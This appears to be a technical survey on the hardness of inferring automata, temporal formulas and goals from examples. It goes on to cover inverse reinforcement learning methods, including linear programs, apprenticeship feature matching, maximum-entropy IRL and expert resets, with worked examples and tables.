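*Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf, 2022) points out that Gold's theorem, the standard citation, is about Mealy machines, not DFAs. Mealy machines attach outputs to transitions instead of states, so they can be smaller than a DFA for the same task. For example, a Mealy machine needs only one state to recognise the strings that end in 0, while a DFA needs two. The paper identifies errors in two later attempts to adapt Gold's construction to DFAs, and gives a new proof that the DFA problem is NP-complete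 even with only two input symbols.

Finding a consistent automaton is still hard if it only has to be fairly small. In 1993, Pitt and Warmuth proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee one with at most mᶜ states, where m is the number of states in the smallest consistent automaton and c is any constant. Chalermsook and colleagues (2014), in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, strengthened the result by proving that for a sample of size n, it is NP-hard to come within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest automaton, for every constant ε above zero. This bound is nearly the strongest possible, since an automaton that stores the sample as a tree comes within a factor proportional to n.

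One way to prove such results uses graph colouring, the problem of colouring the points of a network with at most K colours so that linked points always differ. *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) presents a version of a proof by Zhang. Each point becomes an input symbol that takes the automaton from its start state to some other state. Each link also becomes a symbol. The examples require the automaton to accept when the link's symbol follows that of one endpoint, and to reject when it follows that of the other. The two endpoints must therefore lead to different states, so the states act as colours. An automaton with K + 1 states fits the examples exactly when K colours are enough for the network.

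Dumitru and colleagues also proved that the problem remains NP-complete when all the examples come from one run, with a label after every symbol. On the grid, this would be like watching the robot once with a light that shows at each step whether its route so far is acceptable. They leave open whether finding an approximately smallest automaton is also hard in this case. Earlier work they survey includes polynomial-time algorithms for samples that are complete enough in certain senses, so the arrangement of the examples matters as well as their number. Practical solvers can also handle many samples without such a guarantee.

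### Finding a short formula

Replacing automata with temporal-logic formulas makes some cases easy. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, studied the search for the shortest formula that is true of every positive sequence and false of every negative one. They considered all 32 combinations of five operators ("next", "eventually", "always", "and" and "or"). With a fixed set of letters, the problem is NP-complete for the 19 combinations that contain at least one of four particular pairs of operators, and solvable in polynomial time for the other 13.

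| Operators allowed | Complexity with a fixed set of letters |
|---|---|
| "next" and "and" | NP-complete |
| "next" and "or" | NP-complete |
| "eventually" and "and" | NP-complete |
| "always" and "or" | NP-complete |
| None of these pairs | Polynomial time |

If the set of letters can grow with the problem, "eventually" and "or" on their own also become hard. The proof uses the hitting set problem, which asks for the fewest items that include at least one member of every given set. Suppose the sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. Mascle and colleagues turn each set into a positive sequence with the letter aᵢ in position i if i belongs to the set, and b otherwise:

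- a₁ a₂ b b
- b a₂ a₃ b
- b b a₃ a₄

The only negative sequence is b b b b. Items 2 and 3 hit all three sets, and the formula "eventually a₂ or a₃" accepts all three positive sequences and rejects the negative one. In general, a hitting set with k items gives a formula of size 2k, and a separating formula of that size gives a hitting set with at most k items. Finding the shortest formula therefore solves the hitting set problem.

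Approximation is sometimes easier for formulas than for automata. For formulas with only "next" and "and", Mascle and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm whose formula is at most three times as long as the shortest. This corrects an earlier paper by Fijalkow and Lagarde, which had claimed that no polynomial-time algorithm could guarantee a factor better than logarithmic in the number of examples.

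Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, identify unlimited use of binary operators, which join two subformulas, as a source of hardness. For formulas about single sequences of events, learning is NP-complete whichever binary operators are available, but takes polynomial time if the number of uses is fixed in advance. For two richer logics, one describing branching futures and the other the powers of several agents, learning can remain NP-complete even with that limit. For single sequences, Bordais and colleagues use infinite examples in which several facts can hold at once, whereas Mascle and colleagues use finite sequences with one letter per position, so some combinations of operators that are easy in one paper are hard in the other.

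The classification by Mascle and colleagues does not cover the drying rule, because the rule uses negation and "since". However, the rule has only three binary operators, and the grammar for the 930 candidates also limited how many binary operators a formula could have. That limit kept the list short but excluded any task that needs a longer formula.

Checking one formula against labelled examples also takes little computation. The simple algorithm described by Mascle and colleagues lists formulas in order of size and records in a table where each one is true. For each new formula, this takes time proportional to the number of examples times their length. Only the number of formulas grows exponentially. A learner that uses demonstrations has to search the same formulas, but also needs a planning or counting computation for each.

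### Inferring several goals at once

One result from cognitive science does not rely on labels. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) modelled how people infer goals from actions by applying Bayes' rule to a model of planning, and tested it with videos of agents moving through mazes towards one of three places. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues (2010), in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, showed that the original models, with one goal at a time or a simple sequence of subgoals, are tractable. They also proved that if the agent can have several goals at once, finding the most probable combination of goals is NP-hard.

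Blokpoel's master's thesis of the same title (2010) gives an everyday example. A mother hears her son's stomach rumble and watches him search the kitchen, reject a sour apple and happily eat a candy bar. She concludes that he wanted to satisfy his hunger and to eat something sweet. Two yes-or-no goals have only four combinations, but k such goals have 2ᵏ. Merging them into one large goal would not help, because that goal would need 2ᵏ possible values.

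The proof starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete form of the satisfiability problem. The formula consists of clauses joined by "and", each containing at most three variables or negated variables joined by "or". One example is

(G₁ or not G₂ or not G₃) and (G₃ or G₄ or not G₅)

The construction turns this formula into a goal-inference problem in four steps:

1. Each variable becomes a goal that the agent either has or lacks, with equal prior probability. The example has five goals and 32 combinations.
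2. Each clause becomes an action. The action takes the value "true" with probability 1 if the goals satisfy the clause, and with probability 0 otherwise.
3. A chain of states records whether all the actions so far have been "true". It starts at "true" and stays there only as long as each action is "true".
4. The observer sees "true" for every action and every state, and must find the most probable combination of goals.

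A combination that violates any clause has probability zero, because it could not have produced the observations. In the example, four combinations violate the first clause and four others violate the second. The remaining 24 are solutions of the formula, and a program that finds the most probable combination must return one of them. If a formula has no solution, whatever the program returns will fail a quick check against the clauses. A polynomial-time algorithm for inferring goals would therefore solve 3SAT in polynomial time.

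The published proof assigns probability 1 to a combination that satisfies every clause, but this is the probability of the observations given the goals. In the example, each such combination has probability 1/24 given the observations, since all 24 are equally likely. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because any solution is enough.

Blokpoel and colleagues then used fixed-parameter tractability to look for conditions that make the problem easier. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved in a running time that may grow exponentially in one chosen quantity but grows only polynomially in the size of the rest of the input. Even a large problem is then manageable if that quantity is small.

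Inference is tractable in this sense when the number of goals is small. Three yes-or-no goals have eight combinations, while thirty have more than a billion. Inference is also tractable when the most probable explanation has a high probability, since few other explanations are then plausible. The thesis suggests that people may infer goals quickly in just these situations, and that experiments could test this by varying how ambiguous the goals are.

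More observations do not necessarily make goals easier to infer. The proof adds any number of dummy actions whose probability does not depend on the goals, which makes the sequence longer but no more informative. Additional demonstrations of the same behaviour can be similarly unhelpful.

There is weaker support for the claim that having few observations is also not enough to make inference tractable. To support it, Blokpoel and colleagues put the whole 3SAT formula into the probability table of a single action. The full table for k goals has 2ᵏ rows, so writing it out already takes exponential time, and an observer who has it can look through it for the best combination. The claim therefore holds only if the table is described in compressed form, such as by the formula itself.

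### From the theorems to demonstrations

These theorems all concern the worst case, and instances in practice may be easier. In the grid experiment with 930 candidates, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used a compressed representation to compute q exactly, which took an average of 0.4 seconds per specification. At that rate, evaluating all 930 would take about six minutes.

People also infer goals without trying every possibility. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) tested this with a game where participants guess what word someone is spelling with lettered blocks. A model that samples plausible words from the visible letters and then evaluates them was about as accurate as exact Bayesian inference over hundreds of words, with a fraction of the computation. It also predicted human guesses better than exact inference did. This result is consistent with the theorems because partly built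 words give strong clues about how they will end.

The hardness results for automata and formulas also assume negative examples. If every example is positive, the smallest consistent automaton has a single state and accepts everything. Specification inference rules out that answer by comparing the demonstrations with random behaviour. It is therefore a different optimisation problem, so its hardness has to be proved separately.

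With extra assumptions, the hardness does carry over. Suppose moves never fail, only the traces on a given list are possible, and random behaviour produces each of them equally often. Suppose also that the demonstrations contain every positive trace on the list the same large number of times, and no negative ones. The closed form then gives the highest likelihood to specifications that accept the positive traces and reject the negative ones. A prior that favours small automata selects the smallest of these, and finding it is the NP-hard problem. This sketch requires the class to contain all automata. If the candidates are listed explicitly, the number of steps needed to try them all is proportional to the length of the list, so any remaining hardness must come from the scoring.

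The goal-inference theorem is closer to IRL because its observer sees only unlabelled behaviour. However, its proof sets the action probabilities directly to whatever the clauses require. In IRL, these probabilities must come from an agent planning for a reward in a given environment, and the proof does not show that such an agent could have them.

A literature search found no proof that IRL itself is NP-hard, though one may exist. The theoretical work it found is about ambiguity and data. For example, *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) considers how to recover the whole set of rewards that fit an expert's behaviour, and *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) proves a lower bound on the number of samples this takes. For specification inference, Vazquez-Chanlatte and his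 coauthors base their case on how much computation q takes and how large the tree is. Neither fact proves that finding the best candidate is hard, because a learner can sometimes tell which of two candidates is better without computing either score.

There is good reason not to expect a theorem showing that the simplest form of IRL is intractable. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) consider finite sets of states and actions and a known optimal policy. They express the search for a reward as a support vector machine problem, a type of convex optimisation that standard methods solve in polynomial time. The algorithm never has to list the infinitely many candidate rewards. There is no such assurance for environments where the forward problem, finding an optimal policy for a given reward, is itself NP-hard.

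## Linear rewards: replacing enumeration with constraints and feature matching

Even the earliest IRL algorithms avoid enumeration. They treat the reward as a list of unknown numbers and turn the demonstrator's behaviour into linear constraints on those numbers, so a standard solver can find a suitable reward without testing every candidate. Most of the methods below also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of water tiles a robot crosses, so the learner has to find only the weights.

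### One inequality per alternative action

Suppose the learner knows the transition rule and the demonstrator's entire policy π. A reward explains π if no other policy earns more under it. A direct test would compare π with every other policy. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, so 100 states and 4 actions give 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

Almost all of these comparisons are redundant. If a policy is not optimal, then in at least one state the agent would gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. The learner therefore only has to check these one-step changes. Each of the 100 states has 3 alternative actions, so |S|(|A| − 1) = 300 checks are enough.

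Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* turned these checks into conditions on the reward. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives a short derivation for rewards that depend only on the state. The agent collects the current state's reward whichever action it takes, so only the expected value of the next state matters:

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

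Here V is the value of following π. It satisfies V = r + γP_π V, where r lists the rewards of all the states and P_π is the table of transition probabilities under π. Solving for V gives (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r, where I is the identity matrix, and substituting this into the inequality gives

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0, for every action a

where P_a is the table for an agent that always takes action a, and each row of the result is the condition for one state. Everything except r is known, so the conditions are linear in the reward.

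The all-zero reward still satisfies them, with equality everywhere. A linear program can avoid it by looking for the reward that makes the demonstrator's actions better than the alternatives by the largest total margin. With m(s) for the margin in state s, one such program is:

- maximise Σ m(s)
- subject to V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′), for every state s
- V(s) ≥ r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) + m(s), for every state s and every action a other than π(s)
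- m(s) ≥ 0 and −1 ≤ r(s) ≤ 1, for every state s

The limits on r(s) matter because without them, doubling all the rewards would double the margins. For 100 states and 4 actions, the program has 300 unknowns and a few hundred constraints, which an ordinary solver handles easily.

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026) gives a version for weighted features that tolerates imperfect demonstrators. The demonstrator's action must score at least 1 higher than each alternative, but any of these constraints can be violated for a penalty. The solver minimises the sum of these penalties plus a penalty on large weights. This is a convex quadratic program, so it can also be solved in polynomial time.

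When states or actions are continuous, there are infinitely many inequalities. In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) handle this by writing both the unknown cost (a negative reward) and the value function as weighted sums of known functions, and imposing the inequalities only at randomly sampled state-action pairs. They prove bounds on how many samples are enough to make the result nearly optimal with high probability.

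The basic program needs the demonstrator's action in every state. Five ten-move demonstrations on the 64-tile grid show the robot's action on at most 50 tiles, and probably on far fewer because routes overlap.

### Matching feature averages

Ng and Russell's third algorithm needs only sampled traces. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also work from traces, and they guarantee that the learner's policy will perform nearly as well as the demonstrator's. They assume that the reward of a state is

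R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

where the k features φ are known and the weights w are not. For a car, the features might record which lane it is in and whether it has just hit something. The expected total reward of a policy is then w · μ(π), where

μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

is the list of the policy's expected discounted feature totals. Abbeel and Ng call these "feature expectations".

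Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same total reward whatever the weights are. If the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations are within distance ε of the demonstrator's, its total reward is also within ε of the demonstrator's, as long as the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1. The learner can estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations by averaging over the demonstrations, without knowing what the demonstrator would do elsewhere.

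Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for such a policy in a loop:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, as a vector of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, pass these weights to the planner, which returns the best policy for them.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the list of policies to beat, and return to step 2.

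Step 2 is the quadratic program of a support vector machine that separates the demonstrator from all the other policies.

Suppose a robot must cross two streams. At each one, it can wade through one water tile or take a detour, which adds two steps at the first stream and one at the second. The features are the number of water tiles crossed and extra steps taken, with no discounting. In 15 demonstrations, the robot takes the first detour 10 times and the second 12 times. On average, it crosses 8/15 = 0.53 water tiles and takes 32/15 = 2.13 extra steps. The table shows the loop starting from the policy of wading through both streams.

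| Weights tried (water, extra steps) | Demonstrator's margin | Planner's best route | Water tiles, extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Wade, wade (starting policy) | 2, 0 |
| −0.57, 0.82 | 2.59 | Detour, detour | 0, 3 |
| −0.83, −0.55 | 0.04 | Wade, detour | 1, 1 |

After the third route, no weights give the demonstrator a positive margin, so the loop stops. It has called the planner twice and never evaluated the fourth route. To imitate the demonstrator, the learner chooses at random among the routes it found. It matches both of the demonstrator's averages exactly if it wades through both streams with probability 3/15, takes both detours with probability 10/15, and wades and then detours with probability 2/15.

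The weights in the table do not explain the demonstrations, and the first pair even rewards extra steps. In both rounds, the planner's route earns more than the demonstrator's under the weights being tried, so the demonstrator cannot have been optimal for them. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward and that their guarantee covers only performance. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the "reward" in each round as a classifier that separates the expert from the policies found so far, while the planner searches for a policy that the classifier will misclassify as the expert's.

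Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style aimed at hitting as many cars as possible. After 30 iterations per style, they picked a policy by inspection, and the chosen policy reproduced the style each time. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the "nice" style and 0.234 for the nasty one. The weights made intuitive sense here, although the theory does not guarantee this.

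### How many planner calls the loop needs

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop stops after at most

O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

iterations. Each new policy lets the learner's best mixture move closer to the demonstrator's feature expectations, and the proof shows that the distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor every time. This factor depends on the number of features, the discount and the required accuracy. The number of policies does not appear in it. One of their test worlds was a grid of 128 by 128 tiles with four actions, which has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ deterministic policies but only 64 features, one for each block of 16 by 16 tiles.

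Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007) reduced the number of iterations from O(k ln k) to O(ln k) for a fixed accuracy and discount. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment chooses feature weights to minimise the apprentice's performance relative to the expert's, and the apprentice chooses a policy to maximise it. The payoff table has one row per feature and one column per deterministic policy, so it is far too large to write down, but the algorithm stores only one weight per feature. In each round, the planner finds the best policy for the current weights. The algorithm then shifts weight from features on which this policy does well relative to the expert to those on which it does worse. At the end, the apprentice picks one of these policies at random and follows it throughout.

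The next table applies the formulas from the two papers to an error of at most 10 percent of the largest possible total reward, with feature expectations estimated from demonstrations. Syed and Schapire allow only nonnegative weights, so the last column includes a negated copy of each feature to cover the same rewards.

| Features | Sufficient iterations, Abbeel and Ng | Sufficient iterations, Syed and Schapire |
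|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33,000 | 12,000 |
| 64 | 260,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 million | 31,000 |

The 30 iterations in the driving experiment suggest that these worst-case guarantees are very pessimistic. Each iteration also includes a full planning run, and the computation it requires depends on the number of states. The next section covers ways to reduce that computation.

If the designer knows which features are good and which are bad, and leaves out the negated copies, Syed and Schapire's apprentice can outperform the expert. In their driving simulator, a "bad" expert drove slowly, tried to hit cars and leave the road, and had 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this exactly, while Syed and Schapire's apprentice drove at medium speed without any collisions. This helps if the aim is good driving, but the apprentice's behaviour reflects the designer's opinion of collisions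 more than the expert's objective.

### The planner as a source of constraints

The apprenticeship loop belongs to a wider family of methods from inverse optimisation, a branch of operations research. In the forward problem, a solver chooses the solution x from a feasible set S that maximises d · x. In the inverse problem, the learner knows S and one solution x⁰, and looks for an objective d that makes x⁰ optimal. Usually it wants the objective closest to an initial guess c. There is one constraint for each feasible solution:

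d · x ≤ d · x⁰, for every x in S

In IRL, d is the list of weights, x⁰ the demonstrator's feature expectations, and S the feature expectations of all possible policies.

The number of constraints can be exponential or even infinite, but the learner does not need to list them all. It can choose an objective that satisfies the constraints found so far and use the forward solver to find the best solution under that objective. If that solution is better than x⁰, it supplies a constraint that the current objective violates, so the learner adds this constraint and chooses a new objective. If no solution is better than x⁰, the current objective satisfies all the constraints, including those the learner never listed.

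In *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, Bulut and Ralphs (2021) work through a small example with x⁰ = (0, 3) and c = (2, −1). They measure the distance between two objectives by the largest difference in any coordinate.

| Objective tried | Solver's best solution | Its value | Value of x⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | (3, 0) | 6 | −3 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (3, 1) | 2 | 1.5 |
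| (0.4, 0.6) | (3, 1) | 1.8 | 1.8 |

In the third round, the solver's solution only ties with x⁰, so (0.4, 0.6) is the answer. Two constraints were enough.

In 2001, Ahuja and Orlin used this connection to prove that if the forward problem can be solved in polynomial time for every linear objective, then so can the inverse problem, at least for two standard measures of the distance between d and c. The proof relies on an earlier result that linear programs with exponentially many constraints can be solved in polynomial time if there is an efficient way to find a violated constraint. In IRL with linear rewards, an efficient planner can find one.

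The theorem applies only when the unknown part is a linear objective. Bulut and Ralphs cite a counterexample by Cai and colleagues (1999) about placing a facility at the centre of a network. The forward problem takes polynomial time, but inferring part of the constraints instead of the objective is NP-hard.

The forward problem can also be hard. Bulut and Ralphs study mixed integer linear problems, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. These problems can represent many scheduling and routing tasks, and deciding whether some solution has at least a given value is NP-complete. For the inverse problem, Bulut and Ralphs proved that deciding whether any objective within a given distance of c makes x⁰ optimal is coNP-complete. For problems in coNP, every "no" answer has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

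The reversal occurs because a few feasible solutions are enough to prove that the answer is "no", provided some weighted average of them beats x⁰ under every objective within the allowed distance. An objective can serve as proof of a "yes", but checking it means showing that no feasible solution beats x⁰ under that objective, and there may be exponentially many feasible solutions.

The inverse problem is still not much harder than the forward one. Bulut and Ralphs show that, for the same two measures of distance, it can be solved with a polynomial number of calls to a forward solver, so the difficulty lies within each call. Their result covers mixed integer problems as a class and does not show that inferring rewards is hard for any particular robot.

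### Maximum entropy without listing paths

The robot at the two streams would not fit this framework because its choices are inconsistent. Under any nonzero weights, at least one fixed route earns more than the robot's average, so only zero weights make its behaviour optimal. The feature expectations also don't fully determine its behaviour. They imply that it takes the first detour on 10 of 15 trips and the second on 12, but it could take both on anywhere from 7 to 10 trips.

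Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by choosing the most random distribution over paths that matches the observed feature averages. When moves never fail, the probability of a path ξ is

P(ξ) = exp(θ · f(ξ)) / Z

where f(ξ) lists the feature totals along the path, θ the weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with a higher reward are more likely, but inferior ones remain possible, so an inconsistent demonstrator no longer rules out every reward.

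The learner chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. It can do this by following the gradient of the average log likelihood, which is

observed feature totals − expected feature totals under the current weights

If the demonstrator crosses less water than the model predicts, the learner lowers the weight on water. In deterministic worlds, the log likelihood has no inferior local peaks where gradient ascent could get stuck.

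Ziebart and colleagues use dynamic programming to compute the expected feature totals without listing every path, since the number of paths grows exponentially with the horizon. A backward pass starts at the end and computes, for each state, the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways to continue from there. It builds each sum from those already computed for neighbouring states, so it doesn't need to follow each path separately. Ratios of these sums give the probability of each action. A forward pass then computes how often the agent visits each state. Multiplying each state's features by its visit frequency and summing over states gives the expected totals.

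For the robot at the streams, let θ₁ be the weight on water and θ₂ the weight on extra steps. The backward pass computes

- Z₂ = exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂), at the second stream
- Z₁ = (exp(θ₁) + exp(2θ₂)) · Z₂, at the first stream

With both weights at zero, Z₁ is 4, the number of routes. The model gives each detour a probability of one half, so the expected counts are 1 water tile and 1.5 extra steps. The next table shows the first two gradients, each added in full to the weights, and the final result.

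| Weights (water, extra steps) | Expected totals | Observed totals | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.00, 1.50 | 0.53, 2.13 | −0.47, 0.63 |
| −0.47, 0.63 | 0.40, 2.45 | 0.53, 2.13 | 0.13, −0.32 |
| −2.08, −0.69 | 0.53, 2.13 | 0.53, 2.13 | 0, 0 |

The first update rewards extra steps, because the demonstrator takes more of them than a random robot would. Later updates correct this as a growing penalty on water accounts for the detours. The final weights are −ln 8 per water tile and −ln 2 per extra step, so one water tile is as bad as three extra steps. The robot therefore takes each detour more often than not, and the shorter one more often than the longer. It chooses each independently and takes both on 8 out of 15 trips.

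Thirty streams in a row would give more than a billion routes, but the backward pass would add up only 60 terms. On the slippery eight-by-eight grid with ten time steps, one pass handles 64 tiles × 4 actions × 2 outcomes × 10 steps, or 5,120 combinations, while the tree of histories in the previous section has over a billion leaves. However, the learner has to repeat both passes for every gradient step.

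When moves can fail, the exact version of this model is generally intractable, so Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. This approximation causes the error in the earlier shortcut example. The causal version's gradient has the same form, but the expected totals are computed from the soft Bellman equations, which stay small when the reward depends only on the state.

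Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 states, but only 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 7,403 trips not used in training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route. This was slightly better than the best competing IRL model, at 77.7 percent, and well above the 72.4 percent from predicting the fastest route. To save time, they limited the model to a set of reasonably good paths. The Google Maps model from the background section later learned route preferences on a much larger scale.

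### What the assumption costs

Someone has to supply the features. Abbeel and Ng note that a separate feature for every state-action pair can represent any reward on such pairs. But the number of weights then grows with the size of the world, and a demonstration on one water tile provides no direct information about the reward on another. Using fewer features allows the learner to generalise, but they may omit something that matters to the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest error in the reward, so a small omission does limited harm. They left the automatic construction of features as an open problem.

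Tasks that require memory cause a more serious failure. The features φ(s) depend only on the current state, and as the background section showed, no reward on tiles can express the drying rule. Suppose every demonstration crosses blue, then brown, then yellow, and the learner has found an equally long route that crosses brown, then blue, then yellow. Without discounting, the colour totals match and the margin is zero, so the apprenticeship loop stops and returns a policy that breaks the rule every time. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, since the averages already match.

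Features can refer to "on yellow while wet" if the state includes the right two bits of memory. If the learner does not know which facts about the past matter, it can store many of them. But twenty yes-or-no facts would turn the 64 tiles into as many as 67 million states, and each further fact could double that number. The linear program would need inequalities for all these states, and the other methods would have to plan over them in every iteration.

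In the causal model of specification inference, a complete trace has the value θ · φ(h), a linear reward whose only feature is the specification. Binary search finds the weight easily, but the feature is unknown. One could treat all 930 candidate rules from the grid experiment as features and learn a weight for each. Syed and Schapire's bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so this would add few iterations. However, the planner would have to store enough of the past to evaluate all 930 rules at once, and the result would generally be a weighted blend of rules instead of a single specification.

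## Avoiding a full planning run for every candidate reward

Constraints and feature matching reduce the number of rewards a learner has to try, but each one still requires a planning run. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment needed 30 runs for each driving style. The repeated planning is called the inner loop, and adjusting the reward is called the outer loop. On a small grid with a known transition rule, the inner loop takes a fraction of a second. It takes up most of the running time when the learner doesn't know the transition rule and must find good behaviour for each candidate reward by trial and error.

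### A hard problem inside an easier one

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) criticise standard IRL for repeatedly solving a hard problem, reinforcement learning from scratch, in order to solve an easier one, imitating an expert. Imitation is easier because the demonstrations show which states good behaviour passes through, but the inner loop of standard IRL ignores the demonstrations and has to discover those states itself.

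Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with a binary tree in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the tree has depth 20, so an agent goes left or right 20 times and ends at one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. The expert always goes left, and only the leftmost leaf has a reward. A learner that searches blindly gets no information about where the reward is until it reaches that leaf, so it tries about half a million paths on average and about a million at worst.

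Suppose the learner can start from any state on the expert's path. It first starts one move before the rewarded leaf, tries both moves, and remembers the better one. Next it starts two moves before the leaf, tries both moves there, and finishes each attempt with the move it has already learned. By the time it gets back to the root, it has made 40 attempts with a total of 420 moves, compared with up to 21 million moves for the blind search.

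In IRL, the reward changes in every round, so finding the leaf once is not enough. Wu and colleagues describe candidate reward functions that place one reward on the expert's leaf and another on an arbitrary leaf. A standard inner loop has to search the whole tree again for each candidate.

A learner that stays near the expert's path will usually miss the second leaf, so it will not find the best policy for that candidate reward. But it only has to do as well as the expert under each candidate. Swamy and colleagues proved that expert starting states work for algorithms that optimise a policy fully in each round, though they had concluded the opposite in an early draft. If the outer loop chooses its rewards by a method whose long-run performance is close to that of the best fixed choice, the learner's policies will on average do about as well as the expert under every reward in the class,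 including the true one.

### What expert resets guarantee, and what they cost

For the standard algorithms, Swamy and colleagues prove that there are environments where the number of interactions must grow at least in proportion to

|A|^T

where |A| is the number of actions and T is the horizon. This holds even if the learner only has to come within half of the best possible total reward of the expert's performance.

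They then give two algorithms that start the learner from states in the demonstrations, a technique called expert resets. The first, Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP), works backwards in time as in the tree example and trains a separate policy for each time step. The second, No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM), trains a single policy. It picks a random time step, places the learner in a state that the expert visited at that time, takes one random action, and follows the current policy to the end. In both cases, one iteration needs at most

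O( log(|Π| · |F| / δ) · T³|A|² / ε² )

interactions. Here |Π| is the number of possible policies, |F| the number of candidate rewards, δ the allowed probability of failure and ε the allowed error. With two actions, doubling the horizon from 20 to 40 multiplies T³ by 8 and |A|^T by about a million. The number of candidate rewards appears only inside a logarithm.

The bound covers one iteration. MMDP needs T iterations, while the number NRMM needs depends on the problem.

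However, training with expert resets can let errors build up. If the average training error is ε̄, the resulting policy can fall short of the expert by as much as ε̄T², whereas the loss for standard IRL grows only in proportion to T. Because the learner has practised on the expert's states, a single early mistake can take it to states where it has had no practice, and it may do badly for the rest of the episode. With a horizon of T = 100, a value of at most 1 per step and an average error of 0.001, the quadratic bound allows a loss of 10 and the linear bound a loss of 0.1. Swamy and colleagues construct cases where the loss does grow quadratically, so a better proof could not remove the problem.

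Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's action in each state, has the same worst-case loss and needs no interaction with the environment, so expert resets must have some other advantage. Swamy and colleagues describe a world with three rows, where the agent must stay in the top two and the expert always walks along the middle row. Suppose the policy already trained for the second step sometimes moves down. Cloning still copies the expert's first action and goes straight, so an error at the second step puts the agent in the bottom row permanently. MMDP runs the later policies while it trains the first one, so it learns to move up at the start. The later error is then harmless because it only drops the agent to the middle row.

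Their practical algorithm, FILTER, starts the learner from an expert state with probability α and in the ordinary way otherwise. Setting α to 1 gives NRMM, and setting it to 0 gives standard IRL. The loss is at most the smaller of the two bounds, each computed from the error on its own kind of start. Swamy and colleagues could not prove a stronger guarantee, because good performance on a mixture of starts does not guarantee good performance on either kind.

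In 2023 tests on five simulated tasks, with 25 demonstrations each, FILTER found good policies considerably faster than a strong standard method on four of the tasks. Starting from expert states half the time worked best for walking robots, perhaps because a robot also has to learn to accelerate from rest before it can match the expert's gait. In mazes, where exploration is the main difficulty, starting from expert states every time worked best.

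### When the learner cannot be reset

A simulator can usually place a robot in any state, but this is often impossible in the real world. Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to backflip, which nobody can place halfway through the flip. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

One approach is to add the expert's transitions to the learner's replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which many reinforcement learning algorithms repeatedly draw training batches. Wu and Choudhury (2024) do this in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, so that half of each batch comes from the expert. The learner then trains on high-reward states without having to find them itself.

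Wu and Choudhury also change how the learner estimates values. The learner normally judges a state by the action its current policy would take there. Early in training this action is often poor, so the estimate is too low. For states in the demonstrations, the learner can also see what the expert did next, so its estimate becomes a soft maximum over the values of the policy's action and the expert's.

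The table shows how many iterations a standard maximum entropy method needed to reach 70 percent of the expert's performance on four simulated robots, with and without these changes.

| Task | Standard | Expert data in buffer | Both changes | Speedup from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 | 2.13 |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 | 2.6 |
| Walker2d | 296 | 160 | 88 | 3.36 |
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 | 18 |

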